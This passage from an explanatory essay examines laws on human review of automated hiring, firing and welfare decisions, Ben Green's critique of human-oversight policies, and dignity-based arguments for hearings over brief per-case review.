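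From January 2027, businesses must follow the state's privacy regulations for decisions like these, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the business doesn't have to give applicants the notice and opt-out rights that come with automated decisions.

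This test is more precise than the word "meaningful", and a recruiter who never opens the lower-ranked applications would fail it. But it covers only what the reviewer knows and does, so a company could satisfy it with reviewers who make the decisions worse.

A California law of September 2026 deals with firing by AI alone. The effect of any such rule depends on how much a manager must do before a firing no longer counts as the AI's alone. If she only has to read a recommendation and press a button, employers can comply without changing much.

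Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it for decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law doesn't require employers to appoint a reviewer. Colorado's 2024 law went further by letting people appeal a harmful decision, with human review where technically feasible. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that the Colorado law was due to take effect at the end of June and would require employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. The state had already postponed it once, so employers there should check the current text.

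An employer could avoid New York City's audit law by giving its recruiters more say in hiring decisions, but this would not change its duties in Illinois.

### Could oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He concluded from the research on reviewers that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and don't reliably correct discrimination.

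If that is right, an oversight rule does harm in two ways. First, it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, so a city adopts software it would otherwise have rejected. Second, when the software wrongly flags a family for fraud, the city and the vendor can blame the official who approved the flag, even though they chose the software and gave her 200 files a day to review. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

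Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this case and could reject it. For a welfare system, for example, the agency might have to test officials on files with known errors. If the officials caught only 20% of the errors, the agency could not list their review as a safeguard.

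His claim about what people can do is too sweeping. Allegheny County's hotline workers were more likely to reject wrong scores than right ones, and the lenders who could adjust a credit model had better results. But his proposal to ask each agency for evidence about its own reviewers still makes sense, because reviewers help in some places and do harm in others. That evidence should include a comparison with current practice. Otherwise, a city might reject a mediocre algorithm and keep officials who do worse without it.

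The public review is harder to get right. Ofqual had an outside advisory group whose advice it didn't have to follow. A small town may have nobody who can judge a validation study, and a council could approve a bad system because it is expected to save money. The proposal also concerns governments. An employer has no voters, so a regulator or a works council would have to review its systems.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

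A person may deserve a human decision even if it is no more accurate than an automated one, partly for the sake of dignity. A woman who is about to lose her benefits may reasonably want somebody to listen to her and consider her own circumstances, not only her data. Corrêa and colleagues make a related argument about empathy, using the example of a teacher who extends a failing student's deadlines after learning that he is looking after siblings at home.

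Another reason is that people should be able to contest decisions. An applicant may have an argument that no one anticipated, and the software can't consider it if there is nowhere to enter it. People also want someone to give reasons for a decision and accept the consequences if those reasons are bad. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be liable for the harm it causes, and that naming a human overseer makes it easier to assign responsibility.

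These are good reasons for human involvement, but they don't support every form of it. An official who approves a flag after 43 seconds hasn't listened to anyone and probably can't explain the result. Accountability may not require a reviewer for each case, because a court can hold the company or agency liable. That would often be fairer, since the organization controls the workload and chooses the software.

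These reasons support a hearing for people who object more than they support a brief look at every file. The lender with 12 hours of officers' time a day could give 43 seconds to each of 1,000 applicants, or an hour to each of 12 people who contest a refusal. In that hour, an officer could hear the applicant's account, check the documents and explain her conclusion. The lender would still need to check some refusals at random, because some people with good cases won't object.

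Giving everyone a hearing can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a system alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 welfare decisions, and officials who hear every applicant make 60. Ten more people then get the wrong decision so that all 1,000 can have a hearing. Someone who values dignity highly may accept that, but should openly acknowledge the ten extra errors. If holding hearings only for people who object reduced the errors to 45, most of the conflict would disappear. An agency can test this with a trial.
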